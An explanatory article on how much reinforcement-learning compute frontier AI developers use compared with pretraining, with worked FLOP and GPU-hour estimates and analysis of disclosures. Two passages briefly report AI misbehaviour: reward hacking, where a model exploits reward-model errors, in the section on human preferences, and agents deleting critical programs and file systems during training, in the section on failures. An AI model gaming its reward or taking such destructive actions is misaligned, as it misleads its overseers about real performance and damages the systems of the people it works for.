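# Reinforcement-learning compute at frontier AI labs, compared with pretraining and with academic experiments

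## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the units of compute

Developers of large language models spend computing power on two main kinds of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For years, pretraining used nearly all of the compute. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI compute, judged that the early reasoning models had most likely needed less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts. By 2026, at least one developer said it had used more compute on post-training (all training after pretraining) than on pretraining the underlying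 model.

How large is the RL stage at the leading laboratories, and can researchers elsewhere learn anything about it from experiments thousands of times smaller? The published figures are in FLOP, GPU-hours, days and dollars, and a figure for "post-training" may or may not consist mostly of RL. Any comparison therefore depends on what counts as RL and which unit is used.

### From base model to finished model

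Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Before the next stage of training, developers often do some continued pretraining, which is further next-token training on code, mathematics or long documents.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The model still learns to predict tokens, but from a much smaller set of chosen prompts with good responses. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 800,000 such examples for the reasoning model it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model learns by imitating these examples, so their quality limits what SFT can teach. DeepSeek argues that human-written solutions often leave out the checking and backtracking that a model needs to learn.

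In RL, the model produces its own responses, and only the score comes from outside. DeepSeek tested how far RL alone could go with R1-Zero, which went straight from base model to RL with no SFT. It reasoned well, but its output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek alternated the two methods, starting with a little SFT, then RL, then a larger round of SFT, then RL again. Other developers add further steps. The fully open pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025) goes from SFT to direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and then to RL. The general order is pretraining, then SFT, then RL, though real pipelines can return to an earlier stage.

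### Human preferences and verifiable rewards

RL on language models began with human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. About 40 contractors compared the model's responses, and OpenAI trained a second network, a reward model, to predict which response a person would prefer. It then used RL to raise the language model's score from the reward model. The method made GPT-3 much more useful to customers at a small fraction of the cost of its pretraining.

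This kind of RL was best kept short because a model under long training learns to exploit the errors in its reward model. This is called reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Reward models have such errors because they only approximate human judgement, which is itself noisy (OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time). When DeepSeek trained against its reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept climbing while performance on competitive programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second RL stage.

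A verifiable reward is a score that a program can compute. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with a reference answer, and for a coding problem, it runs the code against tests. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on such rewards for 10,400 steps. The contrast with other kinds of reward explains much of why this kind of RL grew, although one laboratory's experience does not prove that verifiable rewards remain reliable under any amount of training, and programs have loopholes too. Verifiable rewards also cover a narrower range of tasks. For example, DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its RL data because it could not easily determine whether they were correct.

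### One step on one problem

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm used to train R1-Zero. A training problem might be a competition question whose answer is the integer 12.

1. The model writes 16 complete attempts, called rollouts, at the same problem. It samples its tokens at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program reads the final answer of each rollout and gives 1 if it is 12 and 0 if it is anything else. (R1-Zero also received a score for laying out its response in the required format, which is left aside here.)
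3. Suppose four rollouts are correct. The mean score of the group is 0.25. Subtracting it leaves +0.75 for each correct rollout and −0.25 for each wrong one.
4. GRPO divides these by the standard deviation of the group's scores, here 0.43. The results, +1.73 and −0.58, are the rollouts' advantages.
5. The training software changes the weights so that the tokens of the correct rollouts become more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to the advantages.

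The formula is still in use, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives it in the same form, with the same reward of 1 or 0. Each token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct attempt is reinforced too. The advantage also depends on how many of the other rollouts are correct. A correct rollout gets +3.87 if it is the only correct one in 16, but +0.26 if 15 are correct. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the problem contributes no push in either direction, even though generating the 16 answers still took the full amount of compute.

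GRPO is a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. PPO needs a value model, an extra network that estimates from a partial response how well the finished response will score. This network is typically about as large as the language model. GRPO replaces its estimate with the group's average score, which saves memory and computation but relies more on sampling. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often uses far more responses per prompt than preference RL does, because a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other responses in its group.

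Response length affects compute even more. In *DeepSeekMath*, the model generated 64 responses to each question, with a maximum of 1,024 tokens each, so one question used at most about 65,000 tokens. R1-Zero generated only 16 responses per question, but by the end of training each could be as long as 65,536 tokens, so one question could use up to about a million tokens.

Each training step for R1-Zero used 32 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts, for a total of about 5.3 million over the whole run. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and divided them among 16 successive updates, so the weights had changed by the time the last rollouts were used. GRPO corrects for this change using the ratio of the text's probability under the current weights to its probability under the old ones. It clips this ratio to limit how far one batch can move the model. A penalty also discourages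 the model from drifting away from a reference copy, though some later recipes omit it.

### FLOP, GPU-hours and utilisation

The basic unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues gave the standard way of estimating it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). When a model processes a token, each parameter (each of its weights) takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. To learn from the token, the software then runs a backward pass that works out how each weight should change, and this costs about twice as much again. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

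training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives its training set as 300 billion tokens. The rule therefore gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's published figure is 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so that figure is also about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI used the same kind of count, so the agreement is stronger evidence for the unit conversion than for the rule.

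Many current models need one adjustment. In a mixture-of-experts model, the layers contain many parallel sub-networks, or experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The parameters that a token actually uses are the active parameters, and these are the ones that belong in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, makes a good worked example because its developer published everything needed in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

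6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek also reports that this took 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chip. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor occupied for one hour, regardless of how much computation it does. Dividing the FLOP by the hours gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip. The H800 is an export version of the H100 with slower links between chips but about the same peak speed, which Epoch AI, in a 2025 essay on how far reasoning training can scale, puts at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 16-bit arithmetic. The run therefore achieved about 34% of the peak, a fraction called the utilisation. Epoch gives 30–40% as typical of large training runs. However, DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high, and the utilisation measured against that peak is 17%.

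The GPU-hours also show why the formula should count only active parameters. Counting all 671 billion would make the estimate 18 times larger, and each chip would have had to run at about three times its 8-bit peak to finish in that time. A separate calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) arrives at similar figures of 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million GPU-hours.

The rule's weaknesses matter more for RL and for small models than for a large pretraining run. Kaplan and colleagues left out most of the compute used by attention, the operation through which each token draws on earlier ones. This omission matters little when the text is much shorter than twelve times the model's width. For an ordinary model as wide as DeepSeek-V3, that length would be about 86,000 tokens. R1-Zero's longest rollouts came near it, so the rule underestimates their compute. *Reconciling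 Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues also excluded the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, whereas DeepMind's later Chinchilla study included them. The difference is negligible for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters but can be noticeable for one with a few hundred million.

### Ratio, share and scale

The RL-to-pretraining ratio is RL compute divided by pretraining compute, with both in the same unit. The RL share is RL compute as a fraction of the two together. If the ratio is r, the share is r / (1 + r), so a ratio of 1 means a share of 50% and a ratio of 3 means a share of 75%. The ratio and share are nearly equal when RL compute is small relative to pretraining. For example, InstructGPT's RL used 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining, which gives a ratio of 0.016 and a share of 1.6%.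 The difference grows as the ratio rises, so imprecise wording can mislead. RL compute equal to "20% of pretraining" is a share of about 17%, while RL compute equal to "20% of training" is a ratio of 0.25.

The ratio of RL to pretraining compute can also depend on the unit. RL runs tend to have lower utilisation than pretraining, mainly because generating text token by token leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. If an RL run uses a tenth as many GPU-hours as pretraining, at half the utilisation, the ratio is 0.1 in GPU-hours and 0.05 in FLOP. GPU-hours are closer to what the developer paid, while FLOP are closer to how much arithmetic went into the model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of pretraining, measured in GPU-hours.

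A ratio computed from final runs alone can also miss much of the compute a developer used for RL. DeepSeek's total for V3 excludes earlier research and trial runs. Trial runs add substantially to post-training compute. The *Olmo 3* developers ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings, because the theory for RL in particular is less developed. V3's own post-training took only 5,000 GPU-hours, but it used outputs from an R1-series model, and that figure excludes the RL used to train that model.

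"Frontier scale" refers to the training runs behind the most capable models of their time. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest of these used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in total, about thirty times as much as DeepSeek-V3, and that this figure was growing about fourfold a year. "Academic scale" has no agreed boundary, but a reasonable working definition is a run that a university group can pay for, say up to a few thousand GPU-hours, on a model of at most about ten billion parameters that someone else has pretrained. At 30% utilisation, 1,000 hours on an H100 come to about 10²¹ FLOP. If a frontier developer used even a tenth of 10²⁶ FLOP for RL, its run would be 10,000 times larger.

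The experiments by Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, were larger than typical academic experiments but smaller than frontier labs' training runs. Their individual test runs used up to 16,000 GPU-hours, their longest run 100,000, and the whole study more than 400,000. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumes for an H800, the study would cost more than $800,000, and it used a newer chip. They write that progress that depends on experiments of this size "sidelines most of the academic community".

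## Where the compute of an RL run goes

The compute of a pretraining run follows from two numbers, parameters and tokens. An RL run needs a few more, because the model has to write its own training text before it can learn from it. The amount it writes is

tokens generated = steps × problems per step × rollouts per problem × tokens per rollout

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, since the model only has to run forwards. Training on the token then takes the usual 6. For a developer who trains once on everything the model writes,

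RL compute ≈ 8 × active parameters × tokens generated

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning is a small example. Epoch AI counts 90 steps in its RL stage, with 64 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem, and estimates from a graph that rollouts averaged about 10,000 tokens. That comes to about 46,000 rollouts and 460 million tokens. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the formula gives 5.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI's figure is 4 × 10¹⁹ because it used the pretraining rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which doesn't count the compute used to generate the rollouts.

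A training method that penalises drift from a reference copy of the model also runs that copy over every rollout, which adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token. PPO also runs and trains a value model. If a developer trains on the same rollouts several times, each pass takes another 6 FLOP per parameter per token, but the 2 FLOP for generating the rollouts are needed only once.

Developers also discard some rollouts. The recipe that Khatri and colleagues tested drops groups in which every rollout has the same score. If a developer discards half of all generated tokens, generation takes 4 FLOP per parameter for each token kept, and the total rises from 8 to 10.

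The compute needed for grading varies widely. Comparing a final answer with a reference answer takes almost none. For RL on reasoning tasks, *RollPacker* (2025) reports that reward evaluation and the reference model together typically take less than 15% of training time. Using a large model as the grader can take much more. *DeepTrans* (2025) describes a translation model whose RL run used 16 GPUs and 2,000 GPU-hours, with eight of the GPUs used only to run DeepSeek-V3 as the grader.

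### Why generation uses chips poorly

By the formula, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP, but it takes up a far larger share of the GPU time. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Olmo 3*, the developers assigned 20 machines to generation and 8 to training, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting for data. The developers estimate that generation used about 5 times as much compute as training, measured by GPU use, and about 14 times as much for their 7-billion-parameter model. These estimates are rough. The 14 comes from dividing 7 generation machines by 2 training machines, then multiplying by 4 because the training machines were busy only a quarter of the time. The same calculation would give 10 for the larger model, not 5. Even at a ratio of 5, discarding half of all rollouts nearly doubles the GPU time per token that the model learns from,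 though it adds only 25% to the FLOP.

The main cause is that a model writes one token at a time. In training, the whole rollout already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together and use each weight many times after fetching it from memory. In generation, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read the weights again for every new token, and its arithmetic units finish their work long before the next weights arrive.

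Generating many rollouts in parallel helps because each reading of the weights serves all of them. However, each rollout needs its own cache of intermediate results for the tokens so far. The cache grows with the rollout, so fewer long rollouts fit in memory at once. DeepSeek-V3 is a partial exception. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, its attention mechanism compresses the cache so heavily that arithmetic becomes the bottleneck in long texts.

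Rollouts also differ greatly in length, and a synchronous system can't start training until the last rollout in the batch has finished. *DORA* (2026), which describes an RL system for large models, distinguishes two kinds of resulting idle time. On a single machine, the slots of finished rollouts stay empty while one long rollout continues. Across the cluster, machines that have finished all their rollouts wait for the slowest machine. *Seer* (2025) reports that this last phase, when only the longest rollouts are still running, can take nearly 50% of generation time.

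Buying more chips does little to shorten a long rollout, because its tokens have to be generated in sequence. At 50 tokens per second, a rollout of 65,536 tokens takes about 22 minutes, regardless of the cluster's size. Developers could cut the longest rollouts short, but *DORA* argues that these carry some of the richest learning signals.

### Asynchronous generation

The usual remedy is to keep generating rollouts while the weights change, so the model trains on some rollouts from slightly older weights. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a model that DeepSeek deployed in September 2026, describes such a system in detail. DeepSeek now uses this system for nearly all of its RL.

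The same chips alternate between generating rollouts and training. Each time enough rollouts have finished to fill a group, the system starts a new group on another problem, even if the finished rollouts came from different problems. This keeps the number of rollouts in progress roughly constant. Once enough finished rollouts have accumulated, the system pauses the unfinished ones where they are, updates the weights, and resumes them from their stored caches. A long rollout may therefore start under one version of the model and finish under a later one.

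DeepSeek tried two simpler schemes first. Adding a whole batch of problems after each update made the training metrics oscillate. Adding one problem each time a complete group finished caused stalls, because it meant waiting for the slowest rollout in the group.

Asynchrony has its own drawbacks. Short rollouts finish first and fill the early batches, so the model can overfit to short answers. DeepSeek's system can discard some of these early rollouts. It also limits how far the training data may lag behind the current weights, and it excludes the stalest tokens from the update. The model learns nothing from the discarded rollouts and excluded tokens, so the compute used to generate them is wasted. Some systems also rebuild their caches after every weight update, which *History Rhymes* (2025) counts as wasted GPU time.

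According to *ReFlow* (2026), a system that permits only slightly stale rollouts still has to wait for the longest ones, while permitting very stale rollouts can make training unstable. *Seer* reports that many practitioners still prefer synchronous training for this reason.

Two systems reduce idle time without using stale data. *RolloutPipe* (2026) begins training on complete groups while the same weights are still generating the rest of the batch. In its tests, the share of time training chips spent waiting fell from 47–52% to 14–33%. *RollPacker* instead gathers the problems that lead to long rollouts into a few steps, so that most steps finish quickly. The developers measured their own systems, and a frontier run may have a different mix of rollout lengths.

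Separating generation from training also lets a developer use hardware in different places. Cursor, which makes a code editor, generated rollouts in clusters in the United States and Europe, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). After each training step, it sent the clusters only the changes to the weights, which compressed to a few gigabytes for a model of about a trillion parameters.

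### Parity in GPU-hours and parity in FLOP

Utilisation connects the two units:

GPU-hours = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for RL. The RL range is a loose assumption, since the article's appendix gives 1–10%.

Suppose a developer spends 10 million GPU-hours on pretraining and another 10 million on RL, using chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Pretraining at 30% utilisation uses 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and RL at 10% utilisation uses 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. RL therefore takes as many GPU-hours as pretraining but a third of the FLOP, which makes it 50% of the combined total in GPU-hours and 25% in FLOP. At the same 10% utilisation, RL would need 30 million GPU-hours to match pretraining in FLOP.

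Other values from the 5–20% and 15–35% ranges would give FLOP ratios from 0.14 to 1.33. A claim that RL used as much compute as pretraining, such as the one often made about xAI's Grok 4, is therefore not very informative unless its unit is known.

Estimates that start from GPU-hours have the same weakness. Nvidia disclosed 140,000 H100-hours for the RL stage of its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model. Epoch AI converted this to about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP by assuming 30% utilisation, but noted that utilisation in RL could differ. At 5–20% utilisation, the estimate would be between 2.5 × 10²² and 10²³ FLOP.

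### The two estimates for DeepSeek-R1

Epoch AI put DeepSeek's RL at about 20% of pretraining, measured in FLOP, while Khatri and colleagues cite 3.75% for R1-Zero, measured in GPU-hours. Low utilisation during RL cannot explain the gap, because it would make RL's share larger in GPU-hours than in FLOP, and here the FLOP share is larger.

The explanation is that Epoch AI had to guess the batch size. When it made its estimate, shortly after R1's release, DeepSeek had not said how many problems or rollouts went into each step. Epoch AI took about 8,000 steps and an average of 4,000 tokens per rollout from DeepSeek's graphs. For the batch size, it used the settings from DeepSeek's earlier work, 1,024 problems with 64 rollouts each, and called this the biggest source of uncertainty in the calculation. Multiplying these numbers gives about 2 trillion tokens.

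Epoch AI also used 8 FLOP per parameter per token, but derived the figure differently from the formula above. It counted 4 for generation, because attention roughly doubles DeepSeek-V3's generation compute at that length, and 4 for the backward pass. The result was 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the missing settings, which the right-hand column below uses.

| | Epoch AI's estimate | With DeepSeek's disclosed settings |
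|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Problems per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Rollouts per problem | 64 | 16 |
| Total rollouts | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Tokens, at 4,000 per rollout | 2.1 trillion | 21 billion |
| FLOP | 6.1 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²¹ |
| Ratio to pretraining, in FLOP | about 0.2 | about 0.002 |

The right-hand column still depends on Epoch AI's estimate of the average response length, which is probably too low for the full run. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length after step 8,200, and responses became much longer. But an average of 8,000 tokens would raise the ratio only to about 0.004. If every rollout had reached the maximum length, the ratio would be about 0.02, not counting the extra attention compute that long responses require.

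DeepSeek's cost table supports the GPU-hour figure. Training R1-Zero used 512 H800s for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours, which is 3.8% of the 2.664 million used for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues got 3.75% because they rounded the hours to 100,000. The table also lists 5,000 GPU-hours for creating SFT data and 41,000 for R1 itself. The total of 147,000 is 5.5% of pretraining and would cost $294,000 at $2 an hour. This total excludes the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older chips.

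The same table rules out the 20% estimate. Performing 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 101,000 chip-hours would require each chip to sustain 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. That is about five times the rate DeepSeek achieved in pretraining, and well above the chip's peak for 16-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI's cost estimate was much closer than its FLOP estimate. It put the RL phase at about $1 million, or 500,000 GPU-hours, five times the disclosed figure for R1-Zero. The cost estimate was closer because two errors partly cancelled. Epoch AI assumed about 100 times too many rollouts, but it also assumed that RL would use the chips as efficiently as pretraining did. At 4,000 tokens per rollout, the disclosed figures imply a utilisation of about 1.7% of the 16-bit peak, a twentieth of the pretraining figure. Epoch AI had dismissed a utilisation of around 5% as unrealistic.

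The way DeepSeek arranged the run makes such a low number less surprising. Each batch of 8,192 rollouts came to only 16 per chip. With 16 updates per batch, the whole run had 650 rounds of generation, and each round and its updates took 18 minutes on average. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek served R1 to users at 50 tokens per second. At that speed, a rollout takes 11 minutes to reach the original limit of 32,768 tokens and 22 minutes to reach the later one. If at least one rollout in each round reached the limit, waiting for the longest rollouts would take about 143 of the run's 198 hours. The real figure was probably lower, because DeepSeek sped up the longest rollouts with a technique that drafts several tokens at once.

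For R1-Zero, the best-supported ratio is about 4% in GPU-hours and probably below 1% in FLOP. Epoch AI repeated the uncorrected 20% figure in its later essay on reasoning training and suggested it as a possible baseline for OpenAI's o1, which has similar benchmark scores.

### Longer rollouts and the machines around them

R1-Zero was trained on self-contained questions, while newer RL runs train models as agents that read files, run commands and revise their work before the result is scored. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports gains on very long tasks from extending the maximum context in RL to a million tokens.

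Longer rollouts take more compute per score. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, generating and training on a rollout of 4,000 tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A rollout of a million tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 250 times as much. Both may end in a single pass or fail, which provides very little information however long the rollout is. At 50 tokens per second, the longer rollout would also take five and a half hours to generate.

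This comparison is too simple in two respects, which have opposite effects. Much of an agent's context is output from its tools, which the model can process in parallel instead of generating token by token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses only 8 billion active parameters to process input, compared with 16 billion to generate output. The formula also leaves out attention, which in DeepSeek-V3 takes as much compute as the rest of the model once about 5,000 tokens precede the current one. According to Epoch AI, this happens at around 50,000 tokens in Meta's Llama 3 70B.

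Tools take time as well. *ProRL Agent* (2026) divides an agent's rollout into three phases. The speed of the first, starting the container (an isolated software environment), depends mainly on moving data. The speed of the second, running the agent, depends on the GPUs that generate its tokens. The third, the final evaluation, can take a few milliseconds, or several minutes if it runs a full set of software tests. *ProRL Agent* gives each phase its own pool of workers, because running the phases one after another for each rollout would leave expensive GPUs idle while cheap machines worked. The Mellum2 developers went further and moved all reward checking to a separate cluster, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026).

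Failures can also waste a lot of compute. On difficult coding tasks, Cursor's model may make hundreds of tool calls in one rollout, and a hardware fault near the end would waste all of them. Cursor therefore saves snapshots of the environment's memory so that an interrupted rollout can recover. Sometimes the model causes the failure. During training, DeepSeek's agents deleted critical programs and even whole file systems. DeepSeek scores such a crash as a failed attempt, so the model can still learn from the rollout.

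The environments need a lot of hardware of their own. Cursor runs each one on a separate virtual machine and manages hundreds of thousands of these per cluster. For V4.1, DeepSeek needed millions of environments at once. It fits more than 2,500 on one physical server, so a million environments need fewer than 400 servers. These machines mostly use CPUs, and neither the FLOP formula nor a count of GPU-hours includes them.

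## What developers have disclosed about their RL compute

DeepSeek's cost table for R1 gives GPU-hours and dollars for each stage of training. Most other developers that have discussed their RL compute have described it as a multiple of an earlier model's or a fraction of pretraining, often without giving a unit. Readers can still check these statements against one another and against what the developers' hardware could have done.

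### The first half of 2025

In an essay quoted by Epoch AI, published in January 2025 shortly after the release of R1, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that RL spending was still small at every company. "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains," he wrote, adding that companies were moving quickly towards RL budgets of hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

DeepSeek's $294,000 cost for R1 lies between Amodei's two amounts, so his remark fits a case that outsiders can check. Epoch AI was unsure whether Amodei meant particular models, and presumed that his beliefs about other companies were guesses informed by Anthropic's own data. Amodei gave no figure for any Claude model.

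When OpenAI launched o3, four months after o1, its livestream included a chart of scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against training compute. The final version of o3 had ten times the compute of o1. The presenters did not say what kind of compute the chart showed, but Epoch AI argues that it was almost certainly RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which is implausible if that was all the training it had. If the chart did show total compute, OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 from barely started pretraining runs.

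The roughly tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 doesn't establish how much compute either model's RL took relative to pretraining. If o1's RL took 0.4% as much compute as its pretraining, o3's took 4%. If o1's took 10%, o3's took as much as pretraining. Both examples assume that the two models share a base model. Kourabi and Patel (2026), who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, claim in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI used the GPT-4o base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. If they are right, OpenAI's ratio of RL to pretraining compute rose about tenfold between o1 and o3, from an unknown starting point.

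Epoch AI concluded that the RL compute of o1, and most likely of o3, was below the total compute of the largest training runs, though probably not by many orders of magnitude. The second part now has less support, because it relied on R1 and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, whose RL had supposedly taken more than 10²³ FLOP. By DeepSeek's later figures, R1's RL took far less, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra's reached that level only if Nvidia's utilisation was at least 20%.

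Nvidia developed Llama-Nemotron Ultra from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose pretraining took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 35% utilisation, that pretraining would have taken about 32 million H100-hours. Nvidia disclosed 140,000 H100-hours for RL, roughly 0.4% of the pretraining total. Measured in FLOP, the RL share is about 0.4% if the RL run had the 30% utilisation that Epoch AI assumed, and 0.06–0.25% at the 5–20% more typical of RL.

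The percentage is low partly because Nvidia could build on RL that DeepSeek had already done. Before the RL stage, Nvidia fine-tuned the model on reasoning examples generated by DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft likewise fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning on examples from OpenAI's o3-mini, then used less than 0.01% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Both models did well on benchmarks, so a model trained to imitate a reasoning model can evidently perform well with very little RL. Epoch AI doubts that we can infer much from such cases about o1 or o3, which advanced the frontier.

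### Grok 4 and the claim of parity

xAI's claims in July 2025 were of a different order. According to The Information, the company said that it had spent ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. The opening slide of the launch presentation also suggested, somewhat ambiguously, that Grok 4's RL had used as much compute as its pretraining. On the same slide, Grok 3 and Grok 4 had equal amounts of pretraining. Taken together, the claims put Grok 3's RL at about a tenth of its pretraining, which would already have been a higher ratio than R1's.

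The slide did not make the unit clear, and critics soon objected that RL had probably matched pretraining in GPU-time, not in FLOP. Their argument starts from token prices. xAI charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for both models, and a one-to-five ratio is fairly common in the industry. Reading input resembles pretraining, while writing output resembles generating rollouts. If the prices reflect how long each kind of token occupies the hardware, equal GPU-time would mean that RL used only a fifth as many FLOP as pretraining.

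This argument probably overstates the gap, because generation is only part of an RL run. Let one unit of time be what pretraining needs to perform 1 FLOP per active parameter. If training on a token takes 6 FLOP per active parameter at pretraining's utilisation, and generating it takes 2 FLOP at a fifth of that utilisation, the two steps take 6 and 10 units. In those 16 units, RL performs 8 FLOP per active parameter and pretraining would perform 16, so with equal GPU-time RL would use half as many FLOP as pretraining.

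However, prices don't reflect the time that chips spend waiting for the longest rollouts. The *Olmo 3* developers estimated that, for their larger model, generation took about five times as much GPU-time as training. With that estimate, the same calculation gives 8 FLOP in 36 units of time and a ratio of 0.22, close to what the critics claimed.

The size of xAI's cluster also suggests that RL matched pretraining in GPU-time rather than in FLOP. Outside observers estimate that Grok 4's pretraining used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100s about three months, or 216 million GPU-hours. To match this in FLOP, RL would have needed between about 430 million and 970 million GPU-hours. xAI had about 200,000 GPUs by the spring of 2025 and released Grok 4 about five months after Grok 3. The whole cluster could supply roughly 720 million GPU-hours in that time. Matching pretraining in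 GPU-time would have taken about 30% of that supply, while matching it in FLOP would have taken about 60% even at the low end of the range.

This evidence doesn't prove what xAI meant, and the estimate of its pretraining compute is uncertain. But an RL-to-pretraining ratio of 0.2–0.5 in FLOP is more plausible than a ratio of 1. Grok 4's RL would still be far larger than that of the models discussed so far. A fifth of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 6 × 10²⁵, about 18 times the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3.

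### DeepSeek-V3.2

*DeepSeek-V3.2*, released in late 2025, reports in its introduction a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. Its later discussion of the model's benchmark scores gives the same figure, more than 10%, for RL alone.

The difference may be small if RL took nearly all of the budget, but this is hard to know because DeepSeek used RL at two stages. It first trained specialist models in six domains, including mathematics, programming and agentic search, each with large-scale RL. The specialists then produced training data for the final model, which went through thousands of further RL steps on a mixture of tasks. "RL" could therefore refer to the second stage alone or to both.

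The pretraining cost in this ratio is also uncertain. If DeepSeek meant the original pretraining of V3, 10% is about 266,000 GPU-hours, or $530,000, which is at least 1.8 times the total for R1. But V3.2 also had continued pretraining on about 944 billion tokens, some 6% of the number in the original run, and earlier versions of V3 may have had continued pretraining too. The word "cost" suggests that the ratio is in dollars or GPU-hours, and it would probably be lower in FLOP.

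DeepSeek presented the budget as a correction, arguing that open models lagged behind proprietary ones partly because open-model developers put too little compute into post-training. It gave no figure for proprietary developers' post-training compute. In outside estimates, Kourabi and Patel put post-training at about 5% of pretraining compute for Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, and at probably under 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch. They think Google increased post-training compute for Gemini 3 but still used little compared with other labs.

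The estimate for Gemini is consistent with DeepSeek's explanation in absolute terms, although the percentages seem to conflict. For a model pretrained with 10²⁶ FLOP, RL compute equal to 5% of pretraining would be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. A developer with a large pretraining budget can therefore do far more RL than a competitor with a higher ratio of RL to pretraining compute.

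### Cursor's models

Cursor was the developer that claimed to have used more compute for post-training than for pretraining the base model. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026), Cursor said it had scaled RL 20 times further for this coding model than for Composer 1, starting from the same pretrained model.

The announcement did not name the base model or the unit of compute. It also compared all of post-training with pretraining, although its emphasis on RL suggests that RL made up most of post-training. If RL made up nearly all of it, and the ratio of post-training to pretraining compute was only slightly above 1, Composer 1's RL used about 5% as much compute as pretraining. That would be close to DeepSeek's figure for R1, and would show how quickly a company can move from one end of the range to the other while keeping the same base model.

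Cursor has disclosed that it built its next generation of models, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, states that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into "additional training and RL". If the remaining 15% is Moonshot's pretraining, Cursor used about 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot did.

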